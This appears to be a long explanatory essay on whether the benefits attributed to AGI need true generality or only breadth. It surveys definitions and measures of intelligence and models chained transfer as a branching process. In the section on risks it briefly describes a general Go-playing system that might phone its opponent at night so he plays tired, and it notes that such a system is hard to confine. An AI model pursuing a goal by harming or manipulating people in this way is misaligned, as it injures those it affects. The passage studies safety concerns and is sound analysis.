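# Whether the benefits attributed to AGI require generality or only a sufficient breadth of capabilities

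## Which benefits are attributed to AGI, and why ask whether they need generality?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that could do most or all of the intellectual work that people do, including work nobody had specifically prepared it for. Several companies that build AI systems name AGI as their goal. They and others expect it to bring cures for diseases, faster science, more wealth, and help with problems that nobody has yet foreseen.

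There is no agreed definition of AGI, and discussions of it tend to conflate breadth with generality. Breadth is how many kinds of task a system, or a set of systems, can already do. Generality is the ability to carry competence from one domain to another, and from there to others. (Some authors use "generality" to mean breadth.) A person who speaks nine languages has breadth, while someone who can learn any language in a few months, and who finds each one easier for having learned the last, has something closer to generality. People often have both, but a machine could have one without the other, and a benefit that needs one may not need the other.

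### Some basic concepts

A capability is a kind of task that a system performs to a stated standard under stated conditions, such as transcribing clear English speech with at most five wrong words in a hundred. A narrow system, or specialist, has one capability or a small family of them, and its makers would have to redesign or retrain it to do anything else. An email spam filter, for example, can separate junk from other mail but cannot translate or answer messages.

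Most AI systems today acquire their capabilities through training, which adjusts a model until it performs well on a large number of examples. The training distribution is the range of those examples and how often each type occurs. For a learner driver who has practised only on dry streets in daylight, those conditions are the training distribution. An icy road at night is out-of-distribution because it differs in kind from anything she practised on. A wet street at dusk is a milder case, and much of the argument about generality concerns such cases and what a system can build on them.

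Transfer means using what one learned in one domain to perform, or to learn faster, in another. A car driver who moves on to a van, for example, already has some of the skills needed. *General intelligence*, an online reference article on the concept, gives an extreme case in which anyone who can drive a blue car can drive a red one without further practice, because the tasks are nearly identical. Transfer is chainable when competence in the new domain becomes the base for reaching a further one, as when the van driver goes on to learn to drive an articulated lorry.

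A foundation model is a large model that developers train on very broad data and then put to many uses. The model behind a chatbot, for example, may both draft a letter of complaint and explain a tax form. This shows that the model has breadth, but not that it has much generality, because its training data may have contained many complaints and tax forms. Developers often adapt a foundation model to one purpose by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples suited to that purpose.

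An agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps and chooses each action based on the last result. An agent booking a train journey, for example, looks up connections, compares prices, fills in the form, and tries another day if the train is full.

### What people expect from AGI

The fullest statement of AI's medical promise is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Niko McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* summarises the specific hopes, which include preventing and treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers.

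In Amodei's account, a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, arguably drive more than half of the progress in biology. Many of them are tools for measuring living systems or intervening in them precisely, like the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than random search. Some discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could be used for general gene editing. If a shortage of talent limits the rate of discovery, a large supply of artificial talent could raise it tenfold or more. He is very sceptical of getting a century of progress in a single year, since experiments take time and some discoveries have to wait for others. Amodei, who has professional experience in biology, presents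 the tenfold figure as a guess.

He envisions a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new methods. He contrasts this with the common picture of AI as a tool for analysing data. But one success he cites as a proof of principle is AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, which he describes as a narrow tool in a narrow domain. His prediction therefore goes well beyond that evidence, and it is an open question how much of what he predicts a large collection of tools like AlphaFold could achieve.

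Economic abundance is another common promise. OpenAI's 2018 Charter gives the company's mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the fair distribution of those benefits as a question for a global conversation. In *Built for broad benefit*, the company bases its optimism on the belief that AI can expand human capability and prosperity. The term AGI has lost some of its prominence. In *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), heise online reports that the company's new principles are increasingly about the present and no longer only about the future.

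Amodei also hopes for economic growth, especially in poor countries, but is less confident about it than about medicine. Output per person is around $2,000 a year in Sub-Saharan Africa and around $75,000 in the United States. He thinks more intelligence improves technology very directly, but an economy also depends on people, and corruption and weak institutions may limit how much intelligence can narrow the gap.

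A more sweeping promise is that AGI would solve all the other problems for us. This idea goes back at least to the British mathematician I. J. Good (1966), who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design even better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. "Our last invention" has since become a slogan, and people who repeat it often leave out Good's condition.

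Good's argument also includes the promise of faster AI research, which is distinct from the promise of a universal problem-solver. The loop in which machines design better machines involves only one of the many activities in his definition. It does not obviously require skill in medicine or law, although AI research might in practice draw on a wide range of skills.

People also expect AGI to adapt when something unforeseen happens. David Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, describes general intelligence as a "meta-capability" that makes it easier to acquire other capabilities and so to deal with unfamiliar threats and problems, though he presents this view in order to challenge it. Humans are the usual evidence. *General intelligence* gives the example that bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a human can look at both and imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb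 structure inside. An AGI would likewise be able to learn domains it knew nothing about when its makers switched it on. People can commission a specialist system to find new antibiotics, but not to solve a problem that nobody has thought of, which makes this benefit hard to compare with the others.

### Generality, skill and autonomy

The OpenAI Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires autonomy, skill and breadth, but not transfer between tasks. On a literal reading, a large enough collection of excellent specialist systems, each working without supervision, would qualify.

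These properties can vary separately. AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, had extraordinary skill but no generality. *General intelligence* explains that it plans only among legal Go moves and cannot learn any other domain. The same article also allows for a mind that is weaker overall than a human one but could learn a very wide variety of domains, and it therefore warns against treating AGI and "human-level AI" as one concept. Autonomy can also vary separately from breadth. A thermostat runs for years without supervision but does only one thing, while a chatbot that answers questions on a hundred subjects but acts only when asked has a lot of breadth and very little autonomy.

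People can easily credit generality with benefits that have other causes. Amodei, who dislikes the term AGI, describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which combines great skill with great numbers. He also allows that it might involve several interacting models. If these "geniuses" cured a disease, their skill or their number might explain the success, and generality might have contributed little. A fair test compares general and narrow systems of equal skill and autonomy, because comparing a brilliant general system with mediocre specialists would only show that skill is useful.

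### Where the question comes from

The question in its present form comes from a post on LessWrong, an internet forum with a long-standing interest in AI. The author first titled it "Is There a Sound Argument for Generality in AI?" and later renamed it "Is Generality Just a Bag of Capabilities?". The post begins with Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon challenges Socrates to show that justice is good in itself, apart from its rewards. The author similarly asks people who want AGI whether anything of value would be missing if separate narrow models could do every specific thing that AGI is supposed to do, and calls this the subtraction test.

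The author notes that hardly anyone seems to claim generality has value for its own sake. Near the end, the post lists a separate open question, which is whether any benefits of AGI "actually require generality, or merely sufficient breadth of capabilities". Settling the first issue would not settle the second, because even if generality has no value in itself, it may be the only way to get some of these benefits, or there may be another way to get them.

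To sharpen the issue, the LessWrong author imagines two systems:

- System A has 1,000 specific capabilities, with no transfer between them.
- System B has 100 capabilities, which extend to new domains that are only slightly out-of-distribution.

Suppose both systems can read chest X-rays. System A can also do 999 other things, but its skill with X-rays helps with none of them, and it can do nothing with an ultrasound image unless reading ultrasound is one of the 999. System B may be able to extend its skill with X-rays to ultrasound, even if it couldn't already read ultrasound images.

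In the author's view, the comparison depends on what happens after that first step. If System B can use domain X to solve a slightly unfamiliar domain Y, and then use Y to tackle a more distant domain Z, generality is powerful. If System B can go no further than Y, System A may be the more valuable of the two, and what people have called the value of generality would be the value of sufficient breadth. To compare the systems, one would need to know, besides the counts of 1,000 and 100, how many steps System B can take, how reliable it remains along the way, and how many of System A's capabilities are useful.

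### What depends on the answer

If breadth is enough, people can have the benefits without taking the risks that come specifically from building general systems. A reader commenting on Karl von Wendt's essay *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* argues that safe narrow AI could deliver almost every specific benefit we can imagine from AGI, including advances in longevity and better ways to limit climate change, and adds that narrow AI already helps research in many areas. This argument covers only specific benefits and doesn't address the flexibility to deal with unforeseen situations.

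Generality carries risks of its own, because the designers of a general system have far more possible actions to anticipate. For example, one way to improve the odds of winning at Go is to phone the opponent in the middle of the night, so that he plays tired. AlphaGo could never do this, because it has no model of telephones or people and no way to acquire one. A general system with the same goal could learn about both. *General intelligence* uses this example to explain what planning across domains involves, though the example also bears on safety. It would also be hard to confine a general system to approved subjects. When two domains share most of their underlying work, as driving blue cars and driving red cars do, a system that has mastered one needs to learn very little to master the other, and its designers would have to add features to prevent it from doing so.

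Klotz goes further and locates the danger in general intelligence itself, so that even an AGI with well-chosen goals would be dangerous. His evidence is that horseshoe crabs have lasted for over 450 million years without general intelligence, while *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old and already faces threats to its existence that it created itself. This seems a weak basis for conclusions about AGI. We can observe only one species with general intelligence, and the benefits attributed to AGI are things like curing diseases, not the survival of a lineage over geological time. The more ordinary worry, that a system able to learn any domain is harder to predict and contain, does not depend on the evolutionary argument.

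Doing without generality would not remove all risk, because narrow systems can also do harm. A program can design toxic molecules, for example, without knowing about anything else. And if some cures do depend on generality, doing without it would deprive patients of those cures. The LessWrong author concludes that if people want AGI for particular capabilities, they should measure progress by those capabilities instead of by closeness to AGI, and should invest heavily in making narrow systems safe without waiting for general ones.

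## What is left of generality once every capability has been listed?

Measuring progress by particular capabilities makes sense only if a list of capabilities can include everything people want from AGI. The subtraction test checks this by removing generality while keeping every promised capability. If nobody would miss anything, "AGI" was only a short name for the list.

An obvious objection is that narrow models cannot adapt to new circumstances or apply what they have learned to a new field. The test's author replies that adaptability and transfer are themselves specific capabilities, and that wanting to solve many problems means wanting a set of capabilities. On this view, any argument for generality only adds another capability to the list.

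### Is adaptability a capability like any other?

One can describe adaptability as a capability, with a task, a standard and conditions. For example, a system might have to learn unfamiliar board games from their printed rules and, after ten hours of practice on each, reach the level of an average club member in eight out of ten such games.

Unlike other entries on the list, such as "transcribe clear English speech", "master unfamiliar games" does not specify what an engineer should build. Writing ten good game-playing programs would not meet the requirement, because the examiners would then pick other games. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is a "meta-task", one of acquiring skills across a broad range of other tasks. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) cites an older phrase for the same idea,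 the psychologist H. Woodrow's "capacity to acquire capacity".

The result of the subtraction test depends on whether the list includes an entry for learning unfamiliar domains. If it does, the model that handles that entry is not narrow. It has to be able to learn new domains, and to do so repeatedly if the entry also covers building on them. Nothing is missing in this case because generality is still on the list under another name.

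If the list contains only skills that some system has today, removing generality leaves a breadth-only portfolio, which is a fixed set of narrow systems with no transfer between them and no ability to add new members by itself. People may then lose whatever they later want that is not on the list. But the portfolio does just as well if they never want anything further, or if engineers build each new specialist in time.

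Listing every future capability in advance would leave transfer with nothing to add, but nobody can write that list. The promised benefits of AGI include answers to problems that nobody has thought of yet, and nobody knows which skills those will take. Chollet describes a limiting case, a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest stored one. Given unlimited examples, it can master any video game although it barely generalises, but somebody has to know what to put in the table.

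### Fixing the list at a date

The subtraction test is therefore informative only for a list fixed at a particular date. A very thorough list of office work made in 1990 could still have left out maintaining a website. A portfolio of capabilities that covered the whole list would have lacked nothing important in 1991, but it would have lacked a good deal by 2000.

In practice portfolios grow, because engineers notice a need and build another system, so the generality may be the engineers' rather than the portfolio's. Chollet distinguishes situations that are new to a system from situations that are also new to its developers. A chess program constantly encounters positions it has never seen, but its programmers knew the rules and planned for such positions. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, its engineers had done the learning, and neither the program nor what they had learned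 by building it carried over to anything but similar board games. A portfolio that keeps up with new needs thanks to its engineers still depends on generality, but human generality is enough to sustain it, and the same may be true of many of the benefits attributed to AGI.

For some purposes a fixed list of capabilities is sufficient. Chollet himself holds that performance on a task is the right measure if, and only if, doing the task as first specified is the final aim. Someone who wants only a chess-playing machine does not need a system that could learn bridge.

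### Valuable only as a means

Hardly anyone values generality for its own sake, but that does not make it dispensable. Something has intrinsic value if it is worth having apart from its effects, as many people think happiness is, and instrumental value if it is worth having for what it brings about. Kidney dialysis has only instrumental value, but it is irreplaceable for a patient whose kidneys have failed and who has no donor, because nothing else available will keep him alive. If a donor comes forward, a transplant can replace it.

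Whether an instrument is replaceable thus depends on the alternatives, which can differ between benefits. Generality might be the only route to one cure and a slightly cheaper route to another, though it would be "only a means" to both. For each benefit, one has to ask what else would bring it about, at what cost and how soon.

The test leaves room for one counterargument: that adaptability might be part of generality, not merely an effect of it. If generality is the capacity for chainable transfer, this is true by definition. It still doesn't give generality value in itself, because people want adaptability for what it lets them do. But it helps explain why the two are so hard to subtract from each other.

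### Definitions that count what a system can do

The result of the subtraction test depends on whether a definition of AGI scores what a system can do now or how it learns, and published definitions differ on this. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind sort systems by performance and generality. Performance is depth, or how a system compares with people at a given task. Generality is breadth, or "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reproduces both definitions. The performance levels run from 0, for no AI, to 5, for a system that outperforms every human.

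However, the version of the scheme in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists learning new skills as one of a general system's many tasks. A system with a thousand excellent skills but no way to learn another would therefore not count as general.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats generality as one of four properties of an agent, alongside autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised Morris and colleagues for dividing systems only into narrow and general, and proposed five levels based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied those tasks are. Their scale has more levels but still measures breadth.

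The best-known numerical score for AGI comes from *A Definition of AGI* (2025), in which Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which places one general factor at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues took the 16 broad abilities in one standard list and left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. Each of the remaining ten counts for 10% of the total. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. The 2026 paper uses scores from the 2025 paper's table.

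The totals hide differences between components that matter a great deal for transfer. GPT-5 got full marks on two components and zero on one, and Hendrycks and colleagues single out long-term memory storage as a critical deficit of current systems. A system that cannot store what it has learned cannot build on it later unless someone keeps supplying the material. Yet with equal weights, a system with no long-term memory storage could still score 90%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects more generally that the underlying theory does not dictate the weights or the rule for combining them.

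One response to such gaps is to test more. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up to the levels, finds that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and proposes a taxonomy of the abilities an AGI should match. Chollet had argued years earlier that this kind of remedy is limited because developers who know which tasks are coming can prepare a system for all of them. Even a test of two hundred such tasks would not measure how the system handles one its developers did not anticipate.

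A metric from 2021 separates generality from capability, which most definitions run together. It starts from a curve that gives, for each level of difficulty, the share of tasks that a system solves. Capability, written Ψ, is the area under this curve. H is the average difficulty of the tasks that the system solves, with every level of difficulty counted equally. Then:

spread = √(Ψ × (2H − Ψ))

generality = 1 / spread

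On this measure, a system is general if it solves everything up to some level of difficulty and little beyond it. On a scale of difficulty from 0 to 10, a system that solves every task up to 5 and nothing harder has a capability of 5, and so does a system that solves half of the tasks at every level. For the first, the average difficulty of the solved tasks (H) is 2.5, so the spread is zero and the generality, which is the reciprocal of the spread, is infinite. For the second, H is 5, so the spread is 5 and the generality is 0.2.

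The study that introduced the metric tested it on puzzles that involve continuing a series of letters, using results from 48 people and 12 programs. Two programs that relied on arithmetic progressions had high capability but lower generality than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of the kind they were built for but failed on simple ones that followed a different pattern. A system can therefore be highly capable without performing evenly across tasks. Even performance doesn't require transfer either, since a portfolio whose members together solved every task up to difficulty 5 would get a perfect generality score without being able to learn anything.

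Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) build on this metric in *On the Measure of a Model*. They want evaluators to measure generality, defined as expected performance across a whole environment of tasks, instead of "intelligence". In their thought experiment, one engineer designs a robot for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. Another engineer aims at generality and produces a robot that can play all three. But the second engineer had polo among his targets from the start, so his robot may have succeeded simply because his list was longer. The example therefore supports breadth and provides little evidence about transfer.

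### Definitions that measure learning

Legg and Hutter condense many earlier definitions into one, on which intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and that gives a limited total reward. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. An agent's universal intelligence is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across these environments, with each extra bit in an environment's description halving that environment's weight. An environment with a ten-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a twenty-bit description.

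By this measure Deep Blue has very little intelligence. It does extremely well at chess, but chess is one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue scores almost nothing in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, and takes the best action it knows nine times out of ten and a random one otherwise, does better. This is because almost every environment has some regularity that even this agent can exploit.

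Learning affects the score because the agent doesn't know at the start which environment it is in and collects its reward while it finds out. Legg and Hutter point out that solving a difficult problem immediately depends on experience, and that solving it eventually may only take a vast number of guesses. They conclude that intelligence lies in how quickly an agent can adapt.

Even so, the formula does not quite exclude breadth. The weights have a finite sum, so a large enough set of ready-made skills could come arbitrarily close to the top score, provided the agent was told which environment it was facing. The formula does not supply this information, and the set would have to be astronomically large. The formula also treats each environment separately. It does not record whether an agent became competent in one environment by way of another, although a single environment could contain such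 a sequence.

The measure is hard to use in practice because nobody can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. The measure weights simple environments heavily on the basis of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. The weighting also fits poorly with the benefits people expect from AGI, because it gives a coin-guessing game, which has a short description, more weight than a cancer ward.

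Chollet measures learning more directly. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains relative to its built-in knowledge and practice, with more credit for tasks that are further from what it practised. He counts knowledge and practice because developers can increase a system's skill just by adding programming or data. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days of its opening to the public.

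Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation covers new examples of a familiar task, such as a photograph of a cat the system has not seen. Broad generalisation covers a whole field of related tasks, and a robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would have it. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and he reserves the word "generality" for its human-scale form. Extreme generalisation comes close to chainable transfer but differs from it, because a system might succeed at one entirely new task without gaining anything that helps it with another.

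Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency faces two objections. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that this covers everything people mean by intelligence, but concedes that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. That concession is enough for the subtraction test, which concerns how systems acquire capabilities, whatever one calls this. Dhar and colleagues raise the practical objection that scores on ARC, the puzzle benchmark that grew out of Chollet's definition, are a poor guide to which models people prefer to use. This is a good reason not to choose a chatbot by its ARC score, but it doesn't count against measuring learning, since people today mostly ask chatbots to do familiar tasks.

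Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, sides with Chollet. Bakshi's working definition of general intelligence is the capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain, given enough time and information, rather than a set of accumulated skills. However, "enough time" needs a limit, because without one a system that tried every possible answer in turn would also qualify.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) sorts definitions of AGI along two axes. The first is whether the AI can do tasks or can learn to do them. The second is the scope of those tasks, which may be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. In this scheme, OpenAI's Charter definition, which refers to "economically valuable work", concerns doing tasks and has a fairly small scope,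 while Chollet's definition concerns learning them.

They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead of AGI. Such an AI could adapt to outdo people at any task people can perform, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. They reject checklists of fixed competencies because the number of possible skills is effectively unlimited, so testing them one by one would never end. They admit that they have not defined which tasks count as useful.

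Goldfeder and colleagues present this as a turn away from generality and towards specialists, but they reject only the demand that one system should already do everything. A system that could learn to surpass people at anything people do would have a great deal of generality in the sense of transfer, so their disagreement with Chollet is smaller than their title suggests. Their measure also doesn't capture whether a system builds on what it has learned. A system that learned every new task in an hour, but always from the same starting point, would score very well.

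### Are people general?

The same group says that even people are not general. When LeCun made this claim in public, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

LeCun and his co-authors argue that evolution equipped people for the tasks that mattered to their survival, and that people feel general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. It is no longer very hard to write a program that plays far better than Carlsen, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Hassabis answers that LeCun has confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He holds that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that brains are "in fact extremely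 general". Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time, memory or attention, and that under real constraints people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Both sides may be right, since Hassabis is talking about what brains could learn with unlimited resources and LeCun about what they manage with limited ones. Chollet takes a position in between by comparing minds with bodies. Human bodies evolved for running in the East African savanna, and they can also skydive and climb Everest, but they would not survive on the surface of Venus, so they are general only in a limited sense. This limited generality seems to be the relevant kind for the benefits attributed to AGI, because curing a disease does not require competence at a random sample of all computable problems.

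In the chess example, people play poorly by a computer's standards, but people also wrote the programs that beat them. To do so they drew on mathematics, logic, electronics and programming, each of which built on earlier ones. This is chainable transfer, and chess engines have nothing like it. But it took many people several generations, so it is stronger evidence of the generality of humanity than of any single person.

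### An eleventh test and a twelfth

Most of these measures would miss the difference between two hypothetical systems. Both translate ten languages into English, including Spanish but not Portuguese, and each averages 80 out of 100 on ten tests. One is a fixed set of ten specialists, while the other can learn. The eleventh test is in Portuguese, and both systems get a week to prepare with a Portuguese grammar and a thousand translated sentences. The twelfth is in an Amazonian language whose only grammar and dictionary are written in Portuguese.

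| | Average of first ten tests | Portuguese | Amazonian language | Average of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | 80 | 5 | 0 | 67 |
| Learner | 80 | 70 | 55 | 77 |

The first ten tests cannot distinguish the two systems. On the eleventh, the fixed set's Spanish specialist earns 5 points by recognising a few Portuguese words, while the learner earns 70. The twelfth test shows that the learner can use its Portuguese for a further task. A third system would have transfer but not chainable transfer if it matched the learner's 70 points in Portuguese but scored nothing on the twelfth test because it forgot the language when the week was over.

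Adding the new tests to the average does not solve the problem. A better fixed set, with 92 points on each of the first ten tests and the same 5 and 0 on the new ones, would also average 77. Anyone who looked only at the average would think it equal to the learner.

The makers of the fixed set can train a Portuguese specialist, which might reach 85 points and beat the learner at Portuguese. They can then train a specialist for the Amazonian language if they find enough translated sentences. The learner keeps its advantage until they have done so. If the only material is a dictionary in Portuguese, the learner keeps its advantage until somebody who knows Portuguese has turned the dictionary into training data.

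### Measuring chainable transfer

The learner might have scored 55 points on the twelfth test without using what it learned in its week of Portuguese. Its original training might have included the Amazonian language, or it might have worked out the Portuguese grammar from its Spanish. To check, examiners would need to give the Amazonian materials to a second copy of the system that skips the week of Portuguese. If this copy scores 10 points, that week accounts for the other 45. If it also scores 55, the learner can pick up new languages but has not shown that it can build on them.

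The languages would have to be new to the developers as well as to the system, as Chollet requires, and examiners might have to invent them. The examiners would also have to record how many examples and how much practice time, computing power and human help each step used. Human help is easy to overlook, but if an engineer retrains the system after the eleventh test, the later results depend partly on the engineer, and the score reflects the combined work of engineer and system.

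Two steps also show little about how far a system could go. A proper test would need a longer sequence, in which each task is impossible without the one before it, and would score each step separately to show where the system fails. The examiners should repeat the original ten tests at the end, because a system that loses its Spanish while learning Portuguese has exchanged one skill for another and may be less able to take the next step.

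It is less clear how to measure the distance between tasks. Going from one language to ten closely related ones might be a smaller achievement than going from languages to chemistry. One could compare how many examples a system needs with and without the earlier skill. If knowing Spanish cuts the number of examples needed to learn Portuguese by nine-tenths, the two are close. The 2021 paper that proposed the metric suggests that, for learning tasks, difficulty would have to be represented as a graph of which skills depend on which others, as finding food depends on being able to recognise it, and that this will probably take researchers years.

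## When is transfer worth more than a longer list of skills?

System B starts with 100 capabilities that it can extend, while System A has a fixed 1,000. A simple model gives a rough idea of how well System B would have to transfer its capabilities to make up for its shorter list. The model's numbers are chosen for illustration rather than measured, and how well real systems transfer is a separate, empirical question.

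### A model of chained transfer

Suppose that each capability covers one domain and that all domains are equally valuable. Each time System B masters a domain, it tries a few neighbouring domains that it doesn't yet cover, and it succeeds with some of them. R is the average number of new domains that each mastered domain opens:

R = uncovered neighbouring domains tried × chance of success

For example, after chest X-rays, System B might try ultrasound images, CT scans and mammograms. If it has a 30% chance of mastering each, R is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9.

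If System B can take only one step, its 100 starting domains open 90 more at this rate, and it ends with 190. System A, with 1,000, is far ahead. If transfer is chainable, the 90 new domains open another 81, those open about 73, and so on. The expected total is then:

100 + 100R + 100R² + 100R³ + … = 100 / (1 − R), for R below 1

At R = 0.9, the whole chain yields 1,000 domains, the same as System A. But chaining alone is not enough, because at R = 0.5 the whole chain yields only 200 domains, barely more than System B would get from a single step at R = 0.9.

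| R | After one step | After seven steps | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 150 | 199 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 180 | 416 | 500 |
| 0.9 | 190 | 570 | 1,000 |
| 0.95 | 195 | 673 | 2,000 |
| 1.1 | 210 | 1,144 | no bound |

The totals in the last column vary enormously, while those in the first hardly vary. When R is near 1, a small difference in R changes the total a great deal. Someone who knew only that R was between 0.85 and 0.95 could expect anything from 667 to 2,000 domains, and could not tell which system was better.

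### Why the threshold is one

Mathematicians call this kind of model a branching process. Francis Galton studied one in the nineteenth century because Victorians worried that aristocratic surnames were dying out. If the men who bear a surname average fewer than one son each, their number tends to shrink each generation until the name disappears, but if they average more than one, the name can spread indefinitely.

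Domains behave the same way in the model. When R is below 1, each round of new domains is smaller than the one before, so the total stays finite. When R is 1, each round adds another 100 domains on average. When R is above 1, the rounds grow, and the expected total is limited only by the number of domains there are to master. At R = 1.1, System B overtakes System A on its seventh step.

The size of the task space eventually limits R, because R includes only neighbouring tasks not yet covered, and a system that has mastered most of a field has few of those left. R therefore cannot stay above 1 forever, but System B may have passed System A long before R falls below 1.

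All these totals are averages, and actual results can differ widely. Suppose the number of domains that each mastered domain opens follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent chance events. Even at R = 1.5, a chain that starts from one domain then dies out about 42% of the time, though with 100 starting domains some chains are practically certain to survive. Below the threshold, luck matters most when R is close to 1. The total of 200 at R = 0.5 has a standard deviation of 20, but the total of 1,000 at R = 0.9 has a standard deviation of 300, so in that tie System B could easily finish with 700 domains or with 1,300.

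### When each step is harder than the last

A constant R is probably too optimistic for System B, because each step takes it further from its original training. Suppose R starts at 1.5 and falls by a fifth at each step, to 1.2, then 0.96, then 0.77. The first two rounds bring 150 and 180 new domains, but later rounds get smaller and the total levels off at about 879, so System B still loses despite starting well above the threshold.

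Small changes would reverse this result. If R starts at 1.6 and declines at the same rate, the total is about 1,054. If R starts at 1.5 and declines by a tenth per step, the total is about 1,972. An examiner who measured only the first step would find R = 1.5 in both the case that ends at 879 and the case that ends at 1,972, which is another reason to test long sequences of tasks.

Some theoretical work supports the idea that transfer weakens with distance. In *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Li and Zhao (2022) study how a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, performs when the examples change. They prove that, under mild conditions on the classifier, its error changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the old examples and the new ones. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move the old examples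 to turn them into the new ones.

The classifier is therefore safe over short distances but has no useful guarantee over long ones. The bound limits how badly the classifier can perform, but it does not prove that distant domains must be hard. It also gives no reason to think that R falls by a fifth at each step rather than by a tenth or a half.

### What theory supports about a single step

The best-supported part of the model is that learning many tasks can make the next one easier. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, imagines a learner in an "environment" of related tasks, such as recognising different handwritten characters. For one kind of neural network, the number of examples that suffices for each task grows in proportion to:

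a + b / n

Here n is the number of tasks the learner studies together. The constant a reflects how many examples a task would need if the learner already knew which features to look for, and b reflects how hard it is to find those features. If a is 100 and b is 10,000, a task studied alone needs about 10,100 examples. With 100 tasks, each needs about 200, and with 1,000 tasks, each needs about 110. The number of examples per task falls quickly at first and then levels off, because sharing features across tasks never reduces it below a.

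Baxter also describes an experiment in which a program learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters and then used it to learn 2,600 characters that it had not seen. This is transfer, but only from some Japanese characters to others. The theory assumes that new tasks come from the same environment as the old ones, so its guarantees don't cover tasks from elsewhere.

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, analyse what a system needs in order to learn one new task after t earlier ones. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the extra error on the new task is at most about:

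(1/ν) × √[(C(H) + t × C(F)) / (n × t)] + √[C(F) / m]

The system has n examples of each earlier task and m of the new one. C(H) is the complexity of the features that all the tasks share, and C(F) is the complexity of the part specific to each task. The first term is the error from learning the shared features imperfectly, and it shrinks as the earlier tasks supply more data. The second term is the error from having few examples of the new task. With plenty of earlier data, the system only has to learn the part specific to the new task, which can take far fewer examples than starting from nothing.

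The symbol ν stands for the diversity of the earlier tasks, or how fully they cover the shared features. If the tasks are much alike, ν is small and the first term is large. This suggests that System B's starting list should be varied as well as long. A hundred kinds of chest X-ray would probably prepare it for fewer new domains than a hundred kinds of medical data.

The result applies only when the tasks share their useful features and all have the same distribution of inputs. These conditions exclude much of what people hope for from AGI. A system that reads X-rays for pneumonia and then learns to read the same X-rays for fractures could satisfy both. Moving from X-rays to ultrasound breaks the second condition because the images are different.

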